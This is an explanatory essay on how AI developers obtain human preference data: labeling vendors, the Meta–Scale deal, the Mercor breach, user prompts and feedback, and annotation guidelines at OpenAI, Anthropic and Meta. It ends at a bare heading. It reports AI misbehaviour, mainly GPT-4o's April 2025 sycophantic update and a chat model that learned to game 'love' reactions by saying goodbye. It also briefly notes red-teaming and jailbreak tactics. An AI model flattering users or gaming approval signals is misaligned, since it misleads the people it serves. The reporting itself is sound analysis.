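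Scale AI's marketing piece *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling* describes an early project for OpenAI in which GPT-2 wrote samples, people rated them and the model trained again. OpenAI needed each label within 30 minutes and about 5,000 labels an hour. That left too little time for several people to check every item, so Scale had trusted annotators prepare hidden test tasks for the others. The method didn't depend on OpenAI's data, so Scale could reuse it for other customers, and the marketing piece made it public.

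Customers try to stop vendors from passing on their data. Lambert wrote that one of his first demands as a buyer would be that the vendor not sell his prompts to anyone else, and vendors claim not to reuse data across contracts. Reused comparisons would have limited value anyway, because the next customer has a different model. But a contract probably can't stop a project manager from remembering which instructions confused annotators, or which screening question caught the careless ones. A lab that hires an experienced vendor is partly paying for lessons from earlier customers' projects, and the vendor will learn more from the lab's own project.

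The vendor may keep that skill to itself, however, and sell only the results. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an article promoting Surge that collecting human data had become closer to "launching a job on a cluster". In 2022, Anthropic's researchers picked crowdworkers by reading the workers' conversations. A customer who can order data this easily has less reason to learn how to choose workers, and becomes more dependent on the vendor.

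Vendors often tell annotators very little. Several recruit through subsidiaries with different names. Scale runs Outlier for language and Remotasks for vision, and Surge runs DataAnnotation. Lambert interprets this as a way for vendors to protect their intentions and true roles. An annotator who doesn't know the client can describe the task but can't tell a rival whose method it is. Annotators do sometimes learn who the client is. The Information, which Lambert quotes, reported that Scale flew about 50 contractors to Austin to review one another's answers to prompts, for a project they learned was for Google's Bard chatbot.

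### Meta's investment in Scale AI

This arrangement depends on the vendor being neutral. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang, then Scale's chief executive, for its new "superintelligence" unit. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that the deal raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' development work. Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties. Google was Scale's largest customer and, according to *Data labeling*, was spending more than $150 million a year there.

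OpenAI's position is less clear. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that OpenAI didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" over acquisitions, and signaled that it would keep working with Scale. Within about a week, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, and said this had begun before Meta's investment. According to the spokesperson, Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more specialized expertise than Scale could offer.

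*Scale AI alternatives for enterprise AI teams* (2025), a post on the hiring site Gun.io, gives a simpler explanation, that Google, OpenAI and xAI all left because a competitor now controlled their vendor. The spokesperson's version is better supported for OpenAI, since Forbes had already reported that the company had been winding down its Scale work for months. Friar's remark doesn't fit well with that version, but a finance chief may not follow every supplier, and the investment could still have hastened a decision OpenAI had already made. The timing of Google's departure points more clearly to the deal, though Google had other options because it had started bringing annotators in-house by 2024.

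The following month, Scale cut 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors. The Gun.io post also claims that researchers at Meta's TBD Labs considered Scale's data low in quality and preferred Surge and Mercor, even though Meta owned half of Scale. This claim needs better evidence, because Gun.io was writing for companies looking for an alternative to Scale.

The departing customers mostly feared revealing their plans. A vendor that receives a large order for legal reasoning tasks, for example, can tell what the customer's next model is supposed to do better, even if it never copies any comparisons. These accounts contain no public evidence that Meta obtained such information through Scale, but the possibility alone gave customers reason to leave, since they would have had little chance of detecting it.

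### The Mercor breach

OpenAI and its competitors had moved some of their work from another vendor they shared to Mercor, which they increasingly used for specialist work. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, and its annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to a group known as TeamPCP, which stole the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. On March 27, 2026, the group used them to publish two malicious versions of the library. These were online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

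Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the theft from Mercor and began auctioning the data. On April 1, a woman in Hawaii filed a class action over the exposure of more than 40,000 people's personal information, possibly including Social Security numbers. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by April 4.

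The labs worried most that the thieves had also taken criteria for selecting data, labeling protocols and training strategies. As of April 4, it was unclear whether they had. Court filings and the hackers' claims list 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These account for nearly all of the four terabytes reported stolen. None is obviously a collection of clients' instructions, but instructions are text and take up very little space. A complete set for every client could be too small to show up in these rounded figures, or could be stored in the source code or the database.

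The Next Web argues that a training method is harder for a competitor to replicate than a dataset, and so more valuable to steal. Some Mercor workers write tasks that a client's current model fails, so a list of those tasks in Mercor's project files could show a rival where the model is weak. The information would go out of date as the client trained newer models. The rivals best equipped to use it were also Mercor customers, with their own experts and guidelines. An outsider who had never managed to get a contract would learn more from the files, but would still need annotators and a training pipeline fast enough to use what they produced.

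## Getting prompts and feedback from real users

A vendor can sell prompts its annotators made up, but it has no record of what a developer's own users ask for. This matters because prompts determine which situations a reward model learns to judge. Lambert writes that they "dictate the training distribution of topics". If no training prompt asks for a cover letter, no annotator marks a specific letter as better than a generic one, and the reward model can only extrapolate from other kinds of writing.

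The models that OpenAI trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets did worse than InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues think this was largely because of the datasets' prompts. Researchers had built those datasets around tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

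### How OpenAI collected customers' prompts

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a connection that lets customers' software send text to the model. Customers rarely sent it plain instructions, presumably because it was bad at following them, so annotators had to write the first prompts. For some prompts, annotators chose any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to label the mood of a tweet, followed by tweets and their labels. For a third kind, OpenAI showed annotators the uses that people had described when applying to join the API's waiting list and asked for prompts to match, which gave the team some idea of what people wanted before customers were sending useful prompts.

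OpenAI could turn one instruction and five labeled tweets into five training prompts, each asking for one tweet's label and showing the other four labeled tweets as examples. This is partly why annotators' prompts make up most of the demonstration data. Only 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts, or 11%, came from users.

OpenAI then trained a first model on demonstrations and offered it in the Playground, a web page where customers could try models by hand. Because this model followed instructions, customers sent it instructions, which OpenAI collected to train the next models. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts (80%) used to train the reward model and all 31,144 prompts used for reinforcement learning.

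OpenAI repeatedly notified Playground users that it might train on what they typed, so people were less likely to contribute data without knowing it. It excluded text sent to the API by customers' finished products, since the people using those products would probably not have seen the notice. But a Playground prompt often gives little sign of what the answer is for. OpenAI stopped asking annotators whether answers were potentially harmful because they had to guess too much about how someone would use the answer.

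The team filtered personal information out of the training prompts, since a model can memorize a customer's details and repeat them to a stranger. It also removed near-duplicates so that annotators wouldn't keep judging almost the same request. Developers often reuse a template and change only the last line, for example. One version of the paper describes checking for prompts that share a long opening, and another describes checking for prompts contained entirely within other prompts.

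OpenAI also capped the prompts it took from each customer, at roughly 200 per organization in one version and 200 per user ID in the other. Without a cap, a single company testing a product could have supplied a large share of the data. For example, if one company had supplied 5,000 of the users' prompts for the reward model, that would have been almost a fifth of them, and the cap would have reduced its share to less than 1%.

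OpenAI split its data into training and test sets by customer rather than by prompt. One customer's prompts tend to resemble each other, so a random split would have put prompts similar to the training prompts into the test set. The model would then have looked better at serving new customers than it was. An outsider could copy all these steps within days once it had customers.

OpenAI's contractors sorted the users' prompts for the reward model into ten categories. Generation, or writing something new, made up 45.6% of the prompts, open questions (those with no text to answer from) 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. The rest included rewriting, summarizing and classifying. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

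InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and do basic coding tasks, although none of the annotators were programmers. When an interviewer asked whether the training method was responsible, Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, said he wasn't sure but suspected that the ability came from the variety of ways customers used the model (Andresen, 2022, *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article on a Scale AI website).

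OpenAI could have tested that guess by training one model on varied prompts and another on the same number of similar ones, but it published no such comparison. GPT-3's pre-training data also included code and text in other languages, so learning to follow instructions in English may have been enough to bring out its skills in both.

### Prompts that annotators invent

Meta's annotators wrote the prompts for Llama 2 and then chose between two answers to each. Touvron and colleagues state that the demonstrations included no data from Meta's users. They had annotators compare only two answers mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible, since ranking several answers takes longer per prompt.

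Invented prompts avoid most questions of consent and privacy, and a developer can request more of the kinds its model handles badly. For safety work, for instance, Meta told annotators to concentrate on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

However, people who invent prompts tend to keep them short. Meta's prompts averaged 31 tokens and those in Anthropic's public helpfulness data averaged 18, while the user prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning averaged 166, with a median of 62. Customers pasted in emails, articles and product descriptions, but annotators inventing requests have no real task that calls for such text. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Meta's and Anthropic's include follow-up messages, which are naturally shorter.

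In Meta's own human evaluations, Llama 2 performed about as well as some closed models, so a developer can build a good chat model without its users' prompts. But Meta used 1.4 million comparisons, and it published no test of whether prompts from real users would have reduced that number.

### Public chat logs as a substitute

Developers without users could also download other people's conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) released a million conversations between 25 models and visitors to a free website. The site included Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they typed. The project collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, but had to suspend the GPT-4 service for several months for lack of money.

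Outsiders couldn't check how closely these logs resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT until *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) published OpenAI's own figures. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use.

| | InstructGPT's user prompts | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT, 2025 study |
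|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Prompts | First messages of 1,000 sampled conversations | Clusters of similar English prompts | Messages |
| Writing | Generation 45.6%, rewriting 6.6% | "Assisting or creative writing" 61.9% | Some clusters | 28.1% |
| Facts | Open questions 12.4%, questions about a supplied text 2.6% | 6.3% | Some clusters | Seeking information 21.3% |
| Ideas and advice | Brainstorming 11.2% | Analysis and explaining decisions 13.6% | No separate figure | Practical guidance 28.3% |
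| Programming | No category | 6.7% | Most questions, in 5 of 20 clusters | 4.2% |

The categories in each row match only loosely. OpenAI's contractors had no category for code, so a request to write a program could count as generation. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring and how-to advice, which the contractors would have split between open questions, brainstorming and chat. WildChat's largest category combines creative writing with "assisting", which could cover many kinds of request. The large share of writing in InstructGPT's data may also reflect its customers, many of whom were developers trying out products such as advertisement generators.

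Programming is easier to compare, and LMSYS-Chat-1M looks far from typical there. Zheng and colleagues warned that their clusters might not reflect what people ask about in the real world. Two clusters were full of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk. Before clustering, the researchers had also dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, which would have removed many quick questions and pasted documents. The logs also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both, reports a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and one of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

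*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% against 0.6% in WildChat. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. From September 2024 onwards, WildChat contained so many automated, template-like prompts that the main analysis excludes that period.

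Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since Microsoft offered it alongside a search engine and simple lookups made up about half to three-fifths of its conversations in 2024. But ChatGPT's figure for programming is close to Copilot's, which supports the conclusion that WildChat overrepresents enthusiasts.

Wrong proportions are fairly easy to correct. Even at 0.6%, a million conversations would include 6,000 about travel, and a developer could sample those more often. Since 2025, developers have also been able to use the proportions published for ChatGPT as a target. Missing kinds of users are harder to make up for. Someone who finds a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, may ask about a holiday quite differently from someone who has never heard of the site.

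A fixed log also goes out of date, whereas a company with live traffic can see usage change as it happens. By July 2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% about a year earlier, and technical help had fallen from nearly 12% of messages to about 5%. On Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found that such shifts came mostly from new users, since individual users barely changed their habits. But on ChatGPT, most of the growth in personal use came from people who had already signed up.

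Even so, old prompts stay useful longer than old comparisons, because a developer can have its own model answer them again. Zheng and colleagues recommended doing this with their prompts, and later open projects used the public logs to build preference datasets.

Zhao and colleagues tested WildChat by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on it. The trained model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat model of that size and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. This is impressive for a free dataset, but the training data included GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers as well as users' prompts, so the score doesn't measure the value of the prompts alone.

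### Users as judges

Paid annotators have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators could guess wrong, and told them to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. The user who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, and the company behind a popular chatbot can ask millions of users for their opinion at almost no cost. Some applications show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better. Lambert notes that some companies may train on these choices and others only use them to compare models. He was once shown two ChatGPT answers so similar that his choice would have given little information about either.

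Users' votes don't make up for weaker answers in the training data. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on user-upvoted conversations with open models. The second scored slightly lower on MT-bench (5.86 against 6.03) and lower on a test of general knowledge (45.0 against 47.7). It was also trained on little more than half as much text, which may explain some of the gap.

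Users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and a company can't slip a test question with a known answer into someone's private conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way around this. The company takes the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. Careful users should then choose A more often than careless ones. In their model,

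P(the user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of choices that would go to A if everyone paid full attention, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, one with η = 0.5 does so 60% of the time, and one who clicks at random does so 50% of the time.

Expectation-maximization estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their history, without using the text of the prompts or answers. It starts with an assumed distribution of η across all users, uses this to estimate each user's η, updates the distribution to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The company then trains only on choices from users whose η is above a cutoff. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models.

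The method needs a fairly long history for each user. With μ at 0.7, a careful user would choose A about seven times in ten choices and a random clicker about five times, which is too close to tell them apart. After 50 choices, the expected counts are 35 and 25, and a cutoff of 31 would sort more than nine in ten of these users correctly. Perhaps few people will answer 50 such requests, and those who do will have seen many answers from a model the company knows is worse.

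The company also has to know μ. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, so the company would still need a few paid judges. The simplest version of their method assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a user with a good reason to prefer model B, perhaps because it handles their subject better, would look careless. OpenAI's screening test had a similar weakness.

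Users also give feedback in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes this feedback as a noisy signal for training. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. A large model resolved 89% of the complaints when given them and 70% when not. A small model resolved 53% and 26%.

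They then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a language model which revision was better. It chose the right one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated the feedback because they relied on judges like this.

Their figures for real conversations are shaky, however, because another language model classified each complaint as resolved or unresolved. Its labels agreed only weakly with a human check, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence is better for errors that the researchers planted themselves, where kappa was 0.81. For those errors, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

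A developer would also have to sort the complaints. A model used to screen them classified only 48% as applicable to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but other users may not want a vegan recipe.

Training on approval can also reward the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to earn "love" reactions. Users often gave these at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version replied "Bye!" to gibberish. The researchers suggested that future work train the model to pursue love reactions only while its helpfulness score stays high.

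Careful users can also like an answer for a bad reason, such as that it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. Lambert, inspired by Schulman, asks whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers to avoid sycophancy. InstructGPT's customers and annotators were different people, but Llama 2's annotators judged answers to their own prompts. The two roles are hard to separate in a long conversation, because someone has to choose an answer before the writer can reply to it.

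### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that showed how badly this can go. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

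In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

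This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. It also didn't say what the main reward signal consisted of. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The tests before release missed the model's sycophancy partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had given the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they used it. The users seemed to like it, but if people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a test too. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it.

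Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong call. The testers had built up tacit know-how over a long time spent learning how the model ought to behave, and they noticed something they couldn't yet measure.

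OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to test some updates first with volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT author who had since left OpenAI, found it interesting that the company was using thumbs data as an additional reward for the first time. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. It is not entirely clear how new the practice was, since OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had described thumbs feedback as one of the ways the company already taught its models. OpenAI said there that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

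## Writing the annotation guidelines

A company can tell its paid annotators what makes an answer good, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button decide that for themselves. The reward model then learns from annotators' judgements that reflect the company's instructions.

Guidelines have to define the qualities that matter, rank them for when they conflict, and give annotators a way to decide borderline cases and ties. Annotators don't need this help with many pairs of answers, because one is plainly better. They need it most when one answer is more useful and the other more accurate, because two careful people might then choose differently.

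### InstructGPT's instructions

OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, with a long excerpt in the paper's appendix. Annotators had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI explained each word mostly through examples.

A helpful answer does what the user meant, even if they phrased it badly. It is clear, doesn't ramble and doesn't assume "football" means American football. It also doesn't make up circumstances. For example, a reply to a real email shouldn't claim that the user is busy this weekend. An email to Socrates is fictional, so it can include any backstory.

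A truthful response includes only information from the original text when summarizing, and it corrects false premises in the user's question. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, rather than that the reasons are unclear.

OpenAI defines a harmless answer as one that treats people with respect, gives no bad real-world advice and contains no sexual or violent material unless the user asked for it. An outsider guessing at this definition could easily have missed the exception for requested material.

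For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness. An answer that did worse on them could still win if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user who owns no measuring spoons asks how to measure 10 ml of vanilla extract for a cake. One answer is "Use two ordinary teaspoons, which hold 5 ml each," and the other is "Use a measuring spoon marked in milliliters." Household teaspoons vary in size, so the first answer is slightly wrong, but the cake will be fine. The second answer is accurate but doesn't help this user. The first answer ranks higher because it meets all three conditions.

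If the user wants to measure a child's liquid medicine and gets the same two answers, the exception no longer applies because the question is medical. The measuring-spoon answer then ranks higher, although it is still not much help. An annotator might also decide that the error is no longer slight, since a wrong dose could hurt the child.

OpenAI didn't define "much" or "slightly", so two annotators could follow the rule and still disagree. When two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

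Scores can be defined more precisely for narrow tasks than seems possible for helpfulness in general. In a separate test, models had to continue a piece of text respectfully, even if the original was rude or violent. Annotators rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 2 and its plausibility from 1 to 7, and OpenAI described what several of the scores meant. For example, a 4 for plausibility meant that the text contained an error the annotator would be a bit surprised to find on the internet.

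### The change of priorities

OpenAI wrote the published guidelines for the final evaluations. Earlier, when annotators labeled the training data, they put helpfulness first, so they would probably have chosen the teaspoon answer to the question about medicine. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels in training and evaluation.

OpenAI didn't fully explain the change, but it said it was looking into teaching models to refuse some requests and that this was difficult. Different applications carry different risks, so the right refusals depend on where a customer uses the model, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. These are good reasons not to put harmlessness first in training, though OpenAI didn't say they were its reasons.

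The instructions also changed throughout the project as researchers gave annotators feedback, changed the questions on the form, rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. The training data therefore mixes judgements made under different versions of the instructions, and OpenAI didn't publish the earlier versions. The final document contains the team's conclusions but leaves out the mistakes that led to them, which probably took more work to learn.

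The mismatch may not have mattered much for InstructGPT itself. Annotators still clearly preferred it to GPT-3 when they judged by different priorities from those used to label its training data. On most prompts, the more helpful answer was presumably also truthful and harmless enough. A team that copied the evaluation version would have got different results mainly on prompts where these qualities conflict.

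### Anthropic's lighter instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach at Anthropic. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, since they weren't trying to define the words. In some conversations, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

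Light instructions are quick to write, and they let annotators consider things that researchers wouldn't have thought to put in a rule. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for this kind of intuition, which people have but can't easily formalize. But when an annotator and a researcher disagree, there is often no rule to settle which of them made the mistake.

Anthropic gave more guidance than its stated approach suggests. Workers on the helpfulness task could open a page of detailed instructions with sample replies and a verdict on each. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply quoting $317 was rated "terrible" because the model had no access to current prices, while a reply that admitted this and gave a rough estimate was good. In another, the model recommends a way to introduce a dog to a cat and says it learned the method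 from its son Cody. Anthropic called this misleading because the model has no son.

The page also had a rule for near-ties. Workers were to choose a button near the middle of the scale if two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its dataset, so this rule kept some of the least informative judgements from reaching the reward model.

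Researchers added to these instructions on Slack, where they talked to their regular workers every day and discussed difficult cases. One message suggested asking the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, in the hope that it would learn to contradict the user.

Written warnings didn't always work. On the detailed page, which was separate from the basic instructions, Anthropic told workers that the model had no internet access and often made up websites, and asked them to be very suspicious of any link. Workers often preferred answers with broken links anyway, as described earlier. Some may never have opened the page. Checking a link also takes time, and most of the data came from people paid by the task, who may have ignored the warning because following it would lower their earnings.

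The reward models had a related weakness, which appeared when Bai and colleagues tested them on pairs for which researchers had already decided the right answer. In the worst failure, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a polished explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the polished answer much higher. Researchers had written both answers by hand, so they differed from the model-written answers used in training. But all three of the most confident mistakes were of this kind, so telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" had clearly not been enough.

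The red-teaming instruction caused a different problem. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the data covered bad behavior thoroughly but contained less about how to respond well to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. In their freely available 2022 paper, they advised others to have annotators choose the better reply instead.

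### Meta's separate guidelines

For Llama 2, Meta wrote one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety. Instructions for building a bomb could count as helpful under the first and unsafe under the second, and annotators didn't have to decide which mattered more.

Meta's safety guidelines covered three areas: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, money and law. They also listed ways a user might try to get around the model's rules, including false premises, misspellings and role play. Meta then described a good response as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and gives further information if possible. Unlike a list of banned topics, this description helps an annotator choose between two answers that both avoid the danger. Meta revised the guidelines as it found new risks.

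Splitting the guidelines makes each judgement simpler and lets a developer change the balance between helpfulness and safety later without collecting all its comparisons again. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected the two goals to conflict. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model predicted 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

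These results don't settle whether separate guidelines work better, because Meta didn't test a combined version. Anthropic also had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. It found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, but a single model trained on both could learn both. The evidence is therefore better for asking annotators two separate questions than for training two reward models.

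Even with separate guidelines, someone has to decide what happens when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and Meta's researchers made some of these decisions themselves. They left out any safety comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer answer. For demonstrations, they told annotators to put harmlessness above helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. This makes the results more consistent but gives annotators less influence over the hardest trade-offs.

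### What the judgements are for

How much a developer should prescribe depends on why it wants other people's judgements. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three possible reasons.

Under the extension model, annotators stand in for researchers who don't have time to judge every answer. They should choose as the researchers would, and the researchers can overrule them. Under the evidence model, annotators know something the researchers don't, either about the facts or about a community's views. Under the authority model, annotators have a right to a say because they represent the public, so the company has a reason to follow their decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong.

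The table gives Coyne's advice on whom to choose, with questions adapted from his examples. He separates evidence about facts from evidence about preferences because they require different people.

| What annotators provide | Whom to choose | What to ask | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Whether the model should sound excited or neutral |
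| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative group, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the model be allowed to give this answer? | Whether to take a stance on who won the 2020 US election |

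Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, which fits its detailed instructions and its test of whether workers agreed with researchers. He classes Anthropic's project as evidence, which fits its lighter instructions. If Anthropic had written a rule for every case, it would mostly have learned how well its workers applied Anthropic's views.

Neither company followed one model consistently. Coyne criticizes OpenAI for telling annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because they couldn't know whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. He suggests such vague instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI followed that instruction with a page of definitions. A better example is the customer-assistant question, which asks for the annotator's own preference in a document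 that otherwise sets out OpenAI's preferences. Anthropic had the reverse problem, because its Slack discussions brought researchers' opinions into judgements that were supposed to be independent.

The agreement rates fit Coyne's suggestion but are weak evidence for it. Agreement was lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but Anthropic compared its workers with its researchers, not with each other. The tasks, answers and people also differed, so the instructions may explain little of the gap. A proper test would give the same pairs to similar annotators with different instructions. Coyne calls for such research and cites survey studies in which small changes in wording substantially changed people's responses.

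The authority model is the hardest to put into practice. A company hires its annotators, writes their questions and decides how to use their answers, so they may have no independent say. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies and then let them make their own decisions. But he thinks annotators would need to be a random or representative group, and the company would have to accept their authority. In these projects, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta neither used such a group nor accepted their annotators' authority. The open Community Alignment project asked annotators for their personal opinions, which suits the authority model or the use of annotations as evidence about preferences, but not the extension model.

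Coyne recommends annotating each quality separately, with its own annotators and instructions. Meta's guidelines were a step in this direction, but "helpfulness" still combines accuracy, which an expert should judge, with style, which the company can reasonably decide. A full separation would be expensive for a small team. The team would also still have to decide how much each quality should count, although Coyne points out that any developer who trains on a single reward score has already made that choice, if only implicitly.

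### Guidelines that leaked

Developers now publish few guidelines, but vendors have to give them to many contractors, and some have reached journalists. Fortune (2023) described instructions for people who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard. One example concerned the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google replied that some workers worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, Google also had workers judge different qualities separately, but some may not have understood which one they were judging.

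Much more came out in 2025. Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven confidential manuals for Google described problems with Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. The Meta files included audio clips and standards for expressive speech, and the xAI files described at least ten projects. Scale began restricting access after the report.

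xAI also employed annotators directly. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, describes a training document that told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Current and former employees helped reporters piece together how this work served Musk's aim of making an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". This is a clear case of extension, since the annotators were applying the owner's view of what a chatbot should be like.

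### Surge AI's safety rules and website list

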